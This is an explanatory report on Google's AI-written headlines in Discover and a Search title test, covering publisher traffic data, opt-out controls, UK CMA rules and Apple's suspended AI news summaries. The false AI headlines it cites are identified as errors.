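| Discover | 37.03% | 60.36% | 65.50% | 67.51% |
| Web search | 51.10% | 32.21% | 28.23% | 27.42% |

The rest came from smaller services such as Google News. NewzDash based an earlier edition of the analysis on 8.1 billion clicks recorded in Search Console, Google's reporting tool for website owners, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Sending More Discover Traffic But Less Search Traffic To Publishers* (2024). It probably used the same kind of data in 2025.

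The percentages are shares of the mobile traffic that publishers get from Google, not of all their traffic, and they don't show whether visits from Discover rose. If a publisher's total traffic from Google had stayed the same, its visits from Discover would have grown by 82% between 2023 and late 2025. If visits from Discover had stayed the same instead, visits from web search would have fallen by about 71%.

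Discover is also less dominant once other sources of readers are included. Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn’t traditional Search* reports data from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers. Across 565 American and British news publishers, search, in which Chartbeat included Discover, supplied 19% of traffic in July, and 96% of that came from Google. If Discover provided two-thirds of Google's part, as in NewzDash's sample, it would account for roughly 12% of all visits. That is a large share for one feed, but most outlets could survive without it.

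Chartbeat's referral counts show that Discover was already sending publishers less traffic when Google introduced AI headlines. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that referrals from Discover to more than 2,500 sites fell by 21% in the year to November 2025, while those from Search fell by a third. Press Gazette later reported falls of 16% for Discover and 34% for Search in the year to December.

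This is compatible with NewzDash's results. Suppose an outlet gets 60 visits from Discover and 32 from Search. If Discover visits fell by 21% and Search visits by a third, it would have about 47 and 21. Discover's share of the two combined would have risen from 65% to 69%, even though visits from both had fallen.

Southern (2026), in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*, reported in September that referrals from Discover were also falling faster than before. Search accounted for 12% of North American publishers' page views in the third quarter of 2026, down from 21% a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*. Chartbeat has sometimes counted Discover as search, so that figure may include Discover.

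Publishers made up some of the difference elsewhere. Rijo notes that overall traffic held steady. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) shows that page views from people moving within the same site rose from about 38% of the total in 2024 to about 41% from November 2025 onward. "Dark social", which covers visits from emails, apps and private messages that leave no record of their source, rose from about 7% in 2024 to 10% in January 2026.

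### Lost clicks

None of these figures separates cards with AI text from ordinary cards, so they can't show whether AI headlines reduced publishers' readership. The timing doesn't show this either, because most of Discover's gain in share came between 2023 and 2024, before Google added AI summaries, and in 2025 Google also brought in posts from social media and changed how it ranked articles. PPC Land reported that after Google's December 2025 update, some site owners who had been getting 300,000 Discover impressions a day said their traffic from the feed had dropped to zero within 48 hours.

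The best experiment on AI text and clicks tested AI Overviews in Google Search rather than headlines in Discover. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the United States who agreed to install a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension randomly left Google Search unchanged for some participants and removed the AI Overviews for others, moving the ordinary results up to fill the gap. A third group used AI Mode for every search, but so many of them dropped out or bypassed the extension that the researchers treat those results as exploratory.

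About 42% of searches triggered an AI Overview. In those searches, people clicked on an average of 0.61 ordinary results if the extension hid the overview and 0.38 if it did not, so the overview reduced clicks by 38%. It also made people a third more likely to click on nothing. The two groups behaved almost identically in searches that did not trigger an overview, so it is unlikely that they just had different habits.

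The effect occurred mostly in searches with the overview at the top of the page, and the three highest results lost the most clicks. Both groups made about the same number of searches, so people did not make up for the lost clicks by searching more.

There are good reasons not to apply the 38% to Discover. Someone who searches for a fact may stop once the AI Overview provides it, whereas people scrolling through a feed haven't asked a question. The experiment also took place on desktop computers, while most people use Discover on phones. An AI headline can also attract clicks as well as prevent them. "Steam Machine price revealed" probably brought Ars Technica some extra visitors, who were then disappointed to find no price in the article. The AI summary on the card is more likely than the headline to keep people from opening the article, because it more closely resembles an AI Overview.

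In their survey, Agarwal and Sen found no measurable difference in search satisfaction between people with AI Overviews and people without them, even though AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by more than a third. If the same is true of Discover, Google's claim that its AI headlines feature "performs well for user satisfaction" tells us almost nothing about how the cards affect publishers.

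Publishers' own figures can be much worse than the experiment's. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told Britain's competition regulator that AI Overviews had cut its click-through rates by as much as 89% (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). That figure is a worst case, and DMG had a reason to emphasise it to a regulator. The 38% is a better guide to the usual effect in Search because it is an average from a randomised experiment.

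Jessie Willms, co-founder of the newsletter *WTF Is SEO?*, sees the loss of clicks as part of a broken bargain. Publishers used to give Google their content in return for a prominent place in its results. Now, Willms told Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), Google uses the content without "giving you any meaningful clicks". Willms was discussing Google's use of AI in general and gave no figures for Discover.

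Kutz, speaking for Google, told The Verge that the trending topic card helps people to "click through". This is plausible, since a clear heading with a dozen links could send readers to outlets they would otherwise never have seen. But Kutz didn't say how many people tap those links, or which sites they reach. Marfeel found that most default links on American cards with AI summaries went to YouTube, and a click there doesn't help a newspaper whose reporting went into the summary.

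Google's executives also reject the idea that the web as a whole is losing visitors. Liz Reid has called the overall volume of clicks from Search "relatively stable", and Nick Fox, a senior vice president, told the BBC that "the web is thriving", according to Abu-Fadel. Both statements could be true even as news publishers lose readers, if the clicks are going to other kinds of site.

### Blame for someone else's words

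A false headline can hurt an outlet's reputation even if it brings in more readers. People who open the article and don't find what the headline described may think the outlet tricked them. Those who never open it may remember the claim and the outlet's name, and think less of the outlet if they later learn the claim was false.

Jim Fisher of PCMag is the clearest example. People read a writer who reviews products and explains regulations mostly because he gets things right, but Google's card made PCMag appear to have made the mistake about the drone ban that Fisher was correcting.

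Louisa Frahm, who directs search strategy at the American sports broadcaster ESPN, wrote on LinkedIn that if Google changes headlines and misrepresents the facts, "long-term audience trust will be compromised". She also called the headline the most prominent way to attract readers while a story is current. Search Engine Journal quoted her post in its article on Google's later test in Search. Outlets put a lot of work into headlines, and losing control of them affects both their traffic and their reputation.

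Willms similarly told CJR that it is "extremely frustrating" when a platform changes a headline, because people already have so many reasons not to trust news organisations. Shelby Blackley, who co-founded the newsletter with Willms and manages search strategy at the sports site The Athletic, felt that "all control is being taken away". Willms admitted that people in these jobs sometimes overreact when a platform changes something, but thought that anything that erodes trust in the news deserved real concern.

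The people making these complaints are not neutral, because their employers compete with Google for readers' attention and for advertising, and some have sued it. Vox Media, which owned The Verge in January 2026, was then suing Google over advertising technology. By October, Penske Media owned The Verge, according to Abu-Fadel, who also reports that a judge had dismissed Penske's antitrust claims against Google in the dispute over AI in Search.

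These interests are a reason to be careful with publishers' predictions, but they matter less for the headlines, which anyone can compare with the articles. The argument about blame depends on what readers think of the outlet afterwards, which the headline experiments did not measure; they tested memory, understanding and belief. To measure blame, researchers would have to show people a false headline beside a real outlet's name, let them discover the error and then ask how much they trusted the outlet. Frahm and Willms may well be right about the result, but for now they are relying on professional experience.

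## Can a publisher or a reader turn the AI headlines off?

Some publishers can now keep their articles out of Discover's generative AI features. This should also keep their names off cards with AI headlines. Google began testing the option in June 2026, so it wasn't available to the outlets whose stories Hollister had collected when those headlines appeared. There is no known equivalent option for readers.

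### The 2026 opt-out

Google offers this option in Search Console as the Search generative AI control. Every site is included by default. If an owner excludes a site, Google stops linking to it in these features and stops using its pages as an "input to generate an AI response or preview", according to Google's *Search generative AI control*. The change usually takes a few days and does not affect the site's ranking elsewhere in Search.

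Google's 3 June announcement of the control, *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, lists three targets: AI Overviews, AI Mode and "AI Overviews in Discover". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls* gives 17 June as the date the control took effect and describes the third target more broadly, as generative AI features in Discover.

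These descriptions clearly cover AI summaries but don't mention headlines. But if the AI headline is part of the overview, as Kutz maintained, removing an outlet from the overview should also remove it from the headline. Google would be inconsistent if it answered publishers' complaints by calling the headline part of the overview but didn't apply their opt-outs to it.

If a publisher excludes its site, the card may still appear, because Google can write about the same event from other outlets' articles. Google warns site owners that the result may resemble their own content. PCMag could have kept its name off the false headline "US reverses foreign drone ban", but readers might still have seen it beside another outlet's name. The articles grouped under the card would also no longer have included the only one known to correct the claim, although its inclusion had not prevented the mistake.

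### The older controls

In January 2026, publishers had only the older controls, which Google designed for other purposes.

| Control | What it blocks | AI summaries in Discover | AI headlines in Discover | Cost in visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search generative AI control (2026) | Links and input in AI features | Blocked | Probably blocked | No visits from AI features |
| nosnippet | Text excerpts and video previews | Probably blocked | Unclear | No excerpts in ordinary results |
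| max-snippet | Excerpts over a set length | Unclear | Unclear | Shorter excerpts |
| Google-Extended | AI training and use in the Gemini app | Not blocked | Not blocked | None in Search |
| Blocking Google's crawler | Reading the page | Blocked as a source | Blocked as a source | Most visibility on Google |
| noindex | The whole page | Blocked as a source | Blocked as a source | All visibility on Google |

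The nosnippet instruction goes in a page's code. Google's *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications* applies it to excerpts in Discover. The document adds that nosnippet stops Google from using the page as a "direct input" for AI Overviews and AI Mode, but doesn't mention Discover there. The instruction probably prevents that use in Discover too, because Google's guide to generative AI features, as it stood on 4 December 2026, requires a page to be eligible for a snippet before it can appear in them. But the guide's examples are also AI Overviews and AI Mode, and a headline is not a snippet, so a publisher can't be sure that nosnippet would stop Google from writing an AI headline.

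An outlet can't apply nosnippet to Discover alone, because Google recognises only two crawler names in these instructions, one for all text results and one for news results. An outlet could, however, drop its excerpts from Google News and keep them in Search.

The max-snippet instruction has the same gap, and a low limit could do harm if it did apply to Discover's AI. A limit that cut off Fisher's PCMag article between its question about the drone ban and the answer would leave the AI with only the false claim. Google also ignores the limit for publishers that have licensed their content to it.

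Google-Extended is a separate instruction in the file that tells crawlers what they may read. It controls whether Google can train Gemini models on a site's content and whether the Gemini app can use that content in its answers. It does not keep a site out of AI features in Search, as Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* explains. Google-Extended might affect the notifications that opened Gemini on Hollister's phone, but Google has not confirmed this.

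If a publisher blocks Google's crawler altogether, Google can't read a nosnippet or noindex instruction on the page, so it ignores both. If Google can crawl the page, noindex removes it from Google's results, which Google says include Discover. None of these controls takes a site out of Discover while leaving it in Search.

### One outlet's choice

A hypothetical technology site gets 100,000 visits a month from Google, including about 67,500 from Discover and 27,400 from web search, the split NewzDash found for late 2025. Apart from that split, the figures in this example are invented. If 8% of the Discover visits come through cards with AI text and 10% of the search visits come through links in AI Overviews or AI Mode, using the new control would put 5,400 Discover visits and 2,740 search visits at risk. If half of those readers found the site anyway through ordinary cards and results, it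 would lose about 4,070 visits, or 4% of its traffic from Google.

With nosnippet, the site would probably lose those visits too, and its search results would no longer have excerpts. If that reduced its ordinary search clicks by 15%, it would lose about 3,900 more visits. Blocking Google-Extended would not reduce its traffic, but the AI headlines would remain. With noindex, it would lose all 100,000 visits. The new control is easily the best of these options for an outlet that has access to it.

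Google doesn't let owners leave Discover's AI features without also leaving AI Overviews and AI Mode, so a third of the visits at risk are in Search, where this site may have no complaint. The site could lose fewer visits by excluding only part of itself. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* describes the control as covering whole domains, but according to Google's help page, an owner can register a directory such as example.com/business/ separately and give it its own setting. If the site's policy coverage attracted the worst headlines and a tenth of the AI visits, the site would lose about 400 visits by excluding only the directory containing that coverage.

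The site would need data from Google to replace the invented percentages with real ones. In June, Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced a dedicated report for Discover, but the report counted only impressions. By December, Google was advising site owners to look for pages with high click-through rates, so it seems to have added clicks, at least for AI Overviews and AI Mode.

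### What regulators changed

The opt-out followed pressure from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). In October 2025, the CMA decided that Google had "strategic market status" in search, which allows the regulator to set rules for Google's conduct. On 28 January 2026, five days after The Verge published Kutz's statement, the CMA proposed a rule on publishers' content in generative AI, and Google announced the same day that it was exploring an opt-out. The CMA imposed the rule on 3 June (*Publisher Conduct Requirement*, 2026), and Google began its test that day.

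Most of the rule took effect on 3 December 2026, but Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers exclude individual pages. The rule protects publishers from any country, but only in AI output shown to people in the United Kingdom, so it would not have applied to the cards that American readers saw. Google went beyond this requirement by promising to extend the control worldwide after testing it in Britain. Search Engine Journal reported that at least one American account had it by July.

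The rule behind Google's control does not name Discover and is less clear about it than the control is. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* covers generative AI features within general search, "such as AI Overviews and AI Mode". That definition is wide enough to include AI summaries in Discover if Discover counts as general search, and the CMA seems to think it does, since it treats Discover as a search feature in another rule. But in its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, the CMA expects the controls to cover services that produce "a substantial amount of generative output" in response to users' queries. Users don't enter queries in Discover, and a headline of four to seven words is not substantial. Google could therefore argue that the rule excludes AI headlines, and perhaps AI summaries in Discover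 too.

The other rule concerns fair ranking. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement*, dated 17 June 2026, name Google Discover as one of the places where Google must rank and present ordinary results fairly. They exempt tests that Google runs on a small share of British search traffic before it takes "a formal launch decision". Deleon's "small UI experiment" sounds like such a test, so the difference between an experiment and a feature can matter legally in Britain. The rule also exempts the design of some search features, which might include the trending topic card, and it covers discrimination between websites, not the accuracy of headlines.

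The CMA's requirements protect accuracy less strongly. Google must take reasonable steps to attribute publishers' content clearly and accurately, and must explain how it measures factuality. The CMA decided not to make Google publish the measurements, because Google's competitors would not have to do the same. It also rejected a special complaints process for misattributed content as too onerous, and noted that publishers could withdraw the affected pages. Withdrawal is little help in a news feed, because if it takes a few days to work, a false headline may already have done its damage and disappeared.

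The European Commission opened an investigation of Google in December 2025. The CMA says it concerns possible anticompetitive conduct in the use of online content for AI, and PPC Land says it concerns how Google's AI features use publishers' and creators' work. Neither description mentions Discover. The investigation is broad enough that it could include AI headlines, but it is unclear whether it does, and opening an investigation does not itself let publishers opt out.

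American publishers have so far sued without success. Judge Amit Mehta dismissed claims by Penske and the education company Chegg, and rejected a proposed class action by Arkansas newspapers, according to Abu-Fadel.

### Is opting out a real choice?

Google's main argument for limiting publishers' control is that readers would suffer without those limits. It warned in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that new controls must not make Search "fragmented or confusing". It told the CMA that Search is one integrated product, and that controls for individual pages would force it to crawl the web constantly, at a cost to itself and publishers. It also argued that a few publishers withdrawing pages would not fix systematic errors, and that it already had every reason to fix those errors because publishers could leave its AI features altogether.

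The CMA agreed that too many controls could confuse publishers, so it did not require a separate one for each AI feature. But it had seen no evidence that page-level controls would need more crawling, and it noted that Google already offers similarly precise controls for other purposes.

Google had been considering publisher controls for some time. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Thought On Six Options For Publishers Controlling AI* (2025) describes an internal document from the American monopoly case against Google, whose options ranged from no new controls to an opt-out for AI Overviews alone. PPC Land reported that in February 2026 a senior Google executive called a clean opt-out a huge engineering project. The work may well have been difficult, but Google was testing a version of the opt-out less than four months later.

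Publishers reply that they can't bargain with a company they depend on. The News Media Association, which represents British news publishers, told the CMA that its members must let Google crawl their work to appear in Search, and that Google exploits this dependence to supply its AI. The new control partly answers this complaint, since a site that uses it keeps its ordinary search results. The CMA has also told Google not to punish these sites by demoting them or removing their snippets.

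The control can't resolve the complaint that one outlet's exit changes very little. Agarwal and Sen measured the effect of removing the overview, but when one outlet opts out, the overview stays and still links to the outlet's competitors. The outlet may therefore give up its own link without getting the lost clicks back. In a competition law journal article reported by Search Engine Journal, Spencer Cohen of Oxford and Todd Davies of University College London, a former Google engineer, argue that an opt-out would be ineffective for publishers.

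John Shehata, chief executive of NewzDash, expects excluded sites to also lose their place in the "Top Stories" rows that appear inside AI Overviews. Google has not confirmed this. NewzDash found that 15.5% of the "Top Stories" rows Google displayed for trending news searches in the United States were inside an AI Overview, but it did not publish its sample size.

Some publishers may have given up this choice by contract. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, reported that new deals with Google prevent publishers from opting out of AI indexing. The CMA lets Google negotiate agreements about the use of the controls, so such a clause does not by itself break the ban on retaliation.

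Opting out makes fairly good sense for Discover alone. The outlet avoids blame for headlines it did not write, and it may not lose many visits, since in Marfeel's data such cards mostly sent American readers to YouTube. The publishers' objection is strongest when it concerns Google's bundling of Discover with Search, because an outlet that opts out to protect its name in Discover has to accept a loss in Search as well.

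### What readers can do

Google has not documented a setting that turns off AI headlines in Discover. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* says users can't turn off AI Overviews in Search either, but can choose a "Web" filter after each search to see only links, an option with no known equivalent in Discover.

The settings available to readers affect which stories Google picks. Following an outlet should bring more of its stories, and marking a topic as uninteresting should bring fewer on that topic, but neither is meant to change who writes the headline. Turning off personalised recommendations changes how Google chooses stories, but Google has not indicated that doing so removes AI text.

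Blocking an outlet over a false headline can punish a publisher that had the facts right, as would happen if a reader blocked PCMag because of the drone card. Hiding the card is fairer and may have some effect, since Google appears to count negative reactions to cards when it evaluates changes. However, Google would not necessarily know that the headline was the reason the reader hid the card.

To find the publisher's headline from the January 2026 card, readers had to tap the outlets' icons or the picture, not the AI headline.

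## Do tests of AI-written headlines usually become permanent?

There are too few known cases to say. Google kept the AI headlines it had tested in Discover. A few months later it tested AI-written titles in Search, but said it had no plans to launch them. Apple withdrew its AI summaries of news alerts after complaints, then brought them back with warnings.

### The test in Google Search

On 20 March 2026, Hollister reported in The Verge's *Google Search is now using AI to replace headlines* that Google had begun replacing headlines in its ordinary search results, the "10 blue links". Over the previous few months, several Verge staff members had seen their articles in Google Search under headlines nobody there had written. The results carried no notice that Google had changed the headlines.

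One of the articles reviewed Cluely, an AI tool that its makers promote as a way to "cheat on everything". The original headline ended "and it didn’t help me cheat on anything". Google cut it to "‘Cheat on everything’ AI tool", which Hollister thought almost sounded like an endorsement. Google also changed "Microsoft is rebranding Copilot in the most Microsoft way possible", a headline about Microsoft's AI assistant, to "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again".

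Google's title for the Cluely review is The Verge's headline with words removed. The Copilot title keeps only one word of the original. It drops Microsoft's name and replaces the writer's joke with another, using a phrase that, according to Search Engine Journal, never appeared in the article.

Three Google spokespeople answered The Verge's questions: Jennifer Kutz and Mallory Deleon, who had also spoken for the company about Discover, and Ned Adriance. They called the test "small" and "narrow" and said Google had not yet approved a fuller launch, but they would not say how small it was. Adriance said the test was not specific to news sites. Kutz said the goal was "better matching titles to users’ queries and facilitating engagement with web content".

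The Cluely title shows how that goal can lead to a title that matches the query better but describes the article worse. Someone who searches for "cheat on everything AI tool" would see exactly those words in the results and know that the page covers the right product, but they would no longer see that the reviewer found the tool useless.

Google confirmed that the test used generative AI. Deleon added that if Google launched something based on the test, "it would not be using a generative model". Google did not explain how it would replace titles without one.

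One possibility is a system that selects text from the page instead of writing it. It would collect candidates such as the headline, subheadings and short phrases, score each one against the query and display the highest-scoring one. Google described the overall idea as an attempt to "identify content on a page" that would make a useful title, which sounds more like selection than writing. Its engineers may have used a generative model as a quick way to find out whether better-matched titles were worth having. This is a guess, but a selecting system could have produced the Cluely title, and the Copilot title only if those words were somewhere on the page.

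The test was hard to observe from outside. Checking from Germany on 22 March, heise online found that two of the affected articles had their original headlines (*Google rewrites headlines in search results with AI*, 2026). A small test would explain this, but heise online noted that Google might be showing the new titles only in certain regions or to certain users.

Hollister conceded that the changed titles seemed rare and called them "downright tame" compared with the ones in Discover. That same week, Discover had run an AI headline about a new 1080p streaming mode for the PlayStation Portal, a handheld games device. The device had actually received a higher-bitrate mode, which streams more data per second.

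### Google's older title changes

Google told The Verge, correctly, that it had been adjusting titles in Search for many years. Google (2021) says it has used text from outside the title element since 2012, and gives examples of the problems its system corrects. If a shop's template leaves a page with the title "| Site Name", Google can add the product's name from a heading on the page. If a forum uses the same title for every season of a television show, Google can add the season number.

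According to The Verge, Google sometimes makes simpler changes to news sites' headlines. It cuts off the beginning or end of a long headline, or shows the one from the article page when the outlet has supplied a different one for search. Hollister found these changes annoying, but the outlet had still written the words. In 15 years of editing technology news, Hollister had never before seen Google replace a headline in search results with one it had written itself.

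The test also reversed part of an earlier decision. In August 2021, Google introduced a new system for titles, described in Search Engine Land's *Google confirms it changed how it creates titles for search result listings*. Until then, Google had often used the searcher's query when it composed a title, but it said it would now generally describe each page the same way whatever the query. Less than five years later, it was testing titles matched to queries again. The query may have mattered throughout, though, since Google still asks site owners who dislike a changed title to consider whether it is "a better fit for the query".

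Southern cited two figures in Search Engine Journal, 61% and 76%, to show how common the older changes are. The first comes from Zyppy's *Google Rewrites 61% of Page Title Tags [SEO Study]*. In early 2022, Cyrus Shepard, who runs Zyppy, which makes tools for search specialists, compared 80,959 title elements from 2,370 sites with what Google displayed on desktop computers. Google had changed 61.6% of them.

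The second figure comes from a separate study by John McAlpin, a search consultant, who described it in Search Engine Land's *Google changed 76% of title tags in Q1 2025*. McAlpin collected the top 20 results for a list of search terms and compared Google's titles with the originals on the same day. McAlpin's *SEO Data Study* gives the share of changed titles as 76.04%.

Both figures make Google sound more intrusive than it usually was. In McAlpin's study, the most common change was removing the site's brand name, which Google did in 63% of the altered titles. If it changed nothing else in those titles, it made other changes to only about 28% of all titles. The true share may be higher, because Search Engine Land also reports that the changed titles kept only 35% of their original words, and removing a brand name would not usually cut that many.

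Shepard likewise acknowledged that many of the changes were minor. Length explains a lot of them, since Google changed 99.9% of titles longer than 70 characters, mostly because they didn't fit. If The Verge also used its 80-character headline about Cluely as the page's title element, Google would almost certainly have shortened it without generative AI, perhaps by cutting off the end.

The two studies' methods differ too much to establish a real increase, though McAlpin treats the difference between their figures as one. Shepard found each page with a "site:" search, which asks Google for pages from a particular address, while McAlpin used terms people search for. If Google adapts some titles to the query, as Zyppy suspected, McAlpin would have found more changes even if Google's system had stayed the same. Portent's *How Often Google Rewrites Our Title Tags* puts the share of rewritten titles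 at 63%, but mentions an Ahrefs study that found only 33.4%. Portent attributes the gap to Ahrefs's very different method.

Google said in September 2021 that it was using title elements about 87% of the time, which seems to contradict all of these figures. Google was probably counting a title element as "used" even when it trimmed the text, whereas the outside studies counted any trimming as a change. If so, Google was using text from outside the title element for only about one result in eight. None of the figures measures how often Google wrote a title with generative AI.

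### The argument from Discover

Several commentators used Discover to predict, or at least warn about, what would happen in Search. Hollister wrote in The Verge that calling the change an "experiment" didn't mean Google wouldn't roll it out, since Google had used the same word for Discover's AI headlines before calling them a feature. Southern saw "the same pattern" in Search. Ben Schoon called the test unnecessary and a "slippery slope" in 9to5Google's *Google Search test replaces headlines and website titles with AI*.

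Google called AI headlines in Discover a small experiment and then kept them. The strongest form of the argument is that Google would probably keep AI titles in Search too, because it was now describing them the same way. None of the commentators gave a probability. Hollister made the more cautious claim that calling something an experiment doesn't rule out a launch, which is true and would remain true even if Google dropped the Search test.

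The stronger claim depends partly on Google's wording. The word "small" is evidence of a coming launch only if Google's spokespeople use it more often for tests that succeed than for tests that fail. In terms of odds,

$$\text{odds of launch after hearing ``small''} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{``small''} \mid \text{launched later})}{P(\text{``small''} \mid \text{dropped later})}$$

Google usually begins a live experiment with a tiny share of users, so a spokesperson could honestly call almost any of them small. That description is about as likely for a test that becomes permanent as for one that doesn't, so it hardly changes the odds.

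The rest of the wording differed. In March, Google said that it had not approved a launch and that a launched version would not use a generative model. Deleon's published statement about Discover in December included neither reservation. "Not yet approved" commits Google to very little, but it is a reason to expect less similarity between the two cases.

The other support for the argument is the precedent itself. Suppose we start with no idea how many of its AI headline tests Google launches, so that every share from 0% to 100% seems equally likely. After *n* tests, of which *k* led to a launch, our best estimate of the share is

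$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

One launch in one test raises the estimate from 50% to 67%. That only just justifies "probably", because the true share still has a 90% chance of being between 22% and 97%. Someone who started with a lower estimate, perhaps because of Google's yearly counts of tests and launches, would end with a lower one.

Discover is also an awkward precedent for Search. In Discover, Google was adding a headline to a card that already had generated text, while in Search it was changing the titles of ordinary results that had none.

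Search also has less need for AI-written headlines than Discover. A Discover card that groups a dozen articles needs a heading, and no outlet has written one for the whole group, but a search result leads to a single page that normally has a title already. Google therefore couldn't use Kutz's defence of the Discover headlines to justify a new title on a single Verge article.

Computing costs may also matter. Google can write one headline for a trending topic and show it to everyone who gets the card. If a title has to match the query, the same page may need many titles, and Google would have to generate them quickly or store them in advance. This could be one reason Google ruled out a generative model at launch, though it did not mention it.

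Google Search's 2021 title system would have been a stronger precedent for the commentators' case. Site owners complained about strange titles after its launch, but Google kept it, saying that in its tests the new titles were "more readable and preferred by searchers", according to Search Engine Land. Google published no more data to support this claim than Kutz did for the one about "user satisfaction".

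Even so, the complaints in 2021 had some effect. Google adjusted the system within weeks, and the share of results that used title elements rose from about 80% to 87%. Sullivan also suggested that Google might give site owners more control over their titles. In March 2026, Southern still found no opt-out from title changes in Google's documentation.

Some people in the search business were less worried about the new test. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Using AI to Create Title Links on SERP* (2026) agreed that news headlines should be left to their authors, but added that many owners of small sites write poor titles or none at all, and that AI could help people find those sites. The writer also wondered how many of the titles Google was replacing had themselves been written by AI. The argument for AI titles is reasonable where the original is missing or useless, but it doesn't apply to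 either of The Verge's headlines.

### What Google did next

Google's next known statement came on 16 April, less than four weeks later, when CJR quoted a spokesperson who referred to the test in the past tense, saying "We ran a small experiment". The spokesperson compared the test to the automated systems Google had long used for titles and snippets, and said it was meant to match titles to queries "when appropriate". CJR reported that Google had no plans to roll it out but would run similar experiments in future.

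The strong prediction had therefore failed, at least for now. On the same assumptions as before, one launch in two tests brings the estimate back to 50%, with a 90% range from 14% to 86%. A later launch could still prove the commentators right, since having no plans for one doesn't rule it out.

Google gave no reason for its decision in its April answer, so it is unclear whether the backlash played a part. The experiment may have reached its planned end, the new titles may have attracted fewer clicks, or Google may have learned what it needed for a different system. Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of The Verge, had called the new titles "the worst kind of slop" in a post quoted by Search Engine Journal. James Ball, political editor of The New World, thought that two or three years earlier Google would have retreated for fear of publishers, and asked whether the media still had "enough clout"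 to get the change reversed.

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that Google had launched AI-written titles in Search. In August, Google's guidance on title links still listed only existing text from the page or elsewhere on the web. One item on the list, "other text contained in the page", is broad, but the guidance did not indicate that Google would use that text to write a new title.

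Another small test could easily go unnoticed because Google does not mark the titles it changes. Southern advised publishers to look up their own articles by hand because no tool does it for them. Google began testing an opt-out in June, but it may not help because Google has not listed ordinary title links among the features covered.

Google was also testing AI text in other parts of the results page. CJR described a test called Web Guide, in which Gemini organises the results and each one has an AI-written description. A publisher's headline could stay unchanged there, with Google's description of the article below it.

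### Apple's news summaries

Apple faced a similar dispute a year before Google. Its AI system, Apple Intelligence, can summarize several iPhone notifications from one app in a single line. Apple had already launched this as an optional feature, so it was not a test like Google's. The feature became available in the United Kingdom in December 2024.

That same week, some users received an alert under the BBC's name that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering the American healthcare executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* says the other two items in the alert, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate.

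The New York Times was also affected. In November, a journalist at ProPublica, an American investigative news site, had posted a screenshot of a Times alert with the words "Netanyahu arrested". The Times had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. Apple's AI had misreported the warrant as an arrest, an error much like the one in Google's drone headline. BBC News could not verify the screenshot, and the Times would not comment on it.

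More mistakes followed. According to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025), one alert with the BBC's logo said before the world darts final was played that Luke Littler had won it, and another said the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Journalists and other users also reported bad summaries of stories from Sky News and The Washington Post.

The BBC complained in December, but Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to make the role of AI clearer. BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* describes further criticism from people who thought a clearer label was not enough. Later that month, Apple switched off the summaries for all news and entertainment apps in a test version of its next software update. It called the suspension temporary and kept the summaries for other apps, but put them in italics.

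The suspension lasted about six months for people who used Apple's test software. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reported on 22 July that news summaries were back. The summaries appeared in italics with the notice "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". Users could now choose which categories of app to include and report bad summaries.

Apple attached a warning to the news category that no other category had. According to AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26*, red text on the settings screen read "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information."

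Apple later restored the summaries for all users with iOS 26. After the first month, 9to5Mac thought they seemed to be working better, but it gave no error rate, and Apple had revealed little about what it had changed. The journalists' organisation Reporters Without Borders had demanded that Apple keep the feature off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. Apple's own warning shows that it had not met that condition.

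### What pushed each company

| | Google Discover | Google Search | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status when the criticism began | Experiment, according to Google | Experiment | Launched as an optional feature |
| Main critics | Technology journalists | Technology journalists and search specialists | The BBC, other media outlets and press groups |
| AI label | Hidden until a tap on "See more" | None | Small icon |
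| One of the worst known errors | A ban reversed that was still in force | A negative review that looked like an endorsement | A murder suspect who had shot himself |
| What the company did | Kept the AI headlines | Announced no plans to launch | Suspended the summaries, then restored them with warnings |

The visibility of the label doesn't explain the different results. Apple marked its summaries with an icon from the start but still had to withdraw them. Google told readers less than Apple did in both of its products, but kept the AI headlines in only one.

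The seriousness of the errors better explains Apple's retreat. A false report that a named defendant has shot himself is much worse than a wrong claim about a games machine. Most of the known mistakes in Discover concerned technology and games, and readers often had to open the article to find them. But Google's titles in Search had the mildest errors of all, so seriousness can't be all that decides whether a company goes ahead.

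Apple also faced a more powerful critic in the BBC, which has a huge audience and could report on its own complaint. Apple first responded by offering only a clearer label. It suspended the summaries only after more outlets and press groups had joined in and a Washington Post columnist had publicised another error. Some of the trade press joined The Verge in criticising Discover, but no major broadcaster is known to have made a complaint like the BBC's.

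The alerts also made the publisher look more to blame. Apple's summaries looked as though they came from the BBC's own app, which the user had installed to get the BBC's news. A Discover card also names an outlet, but it appears in Google's own feed. Readers could misidentify the author in both cases, but on an iPhone this was almost unavoidable unless they knew what the icon meant.

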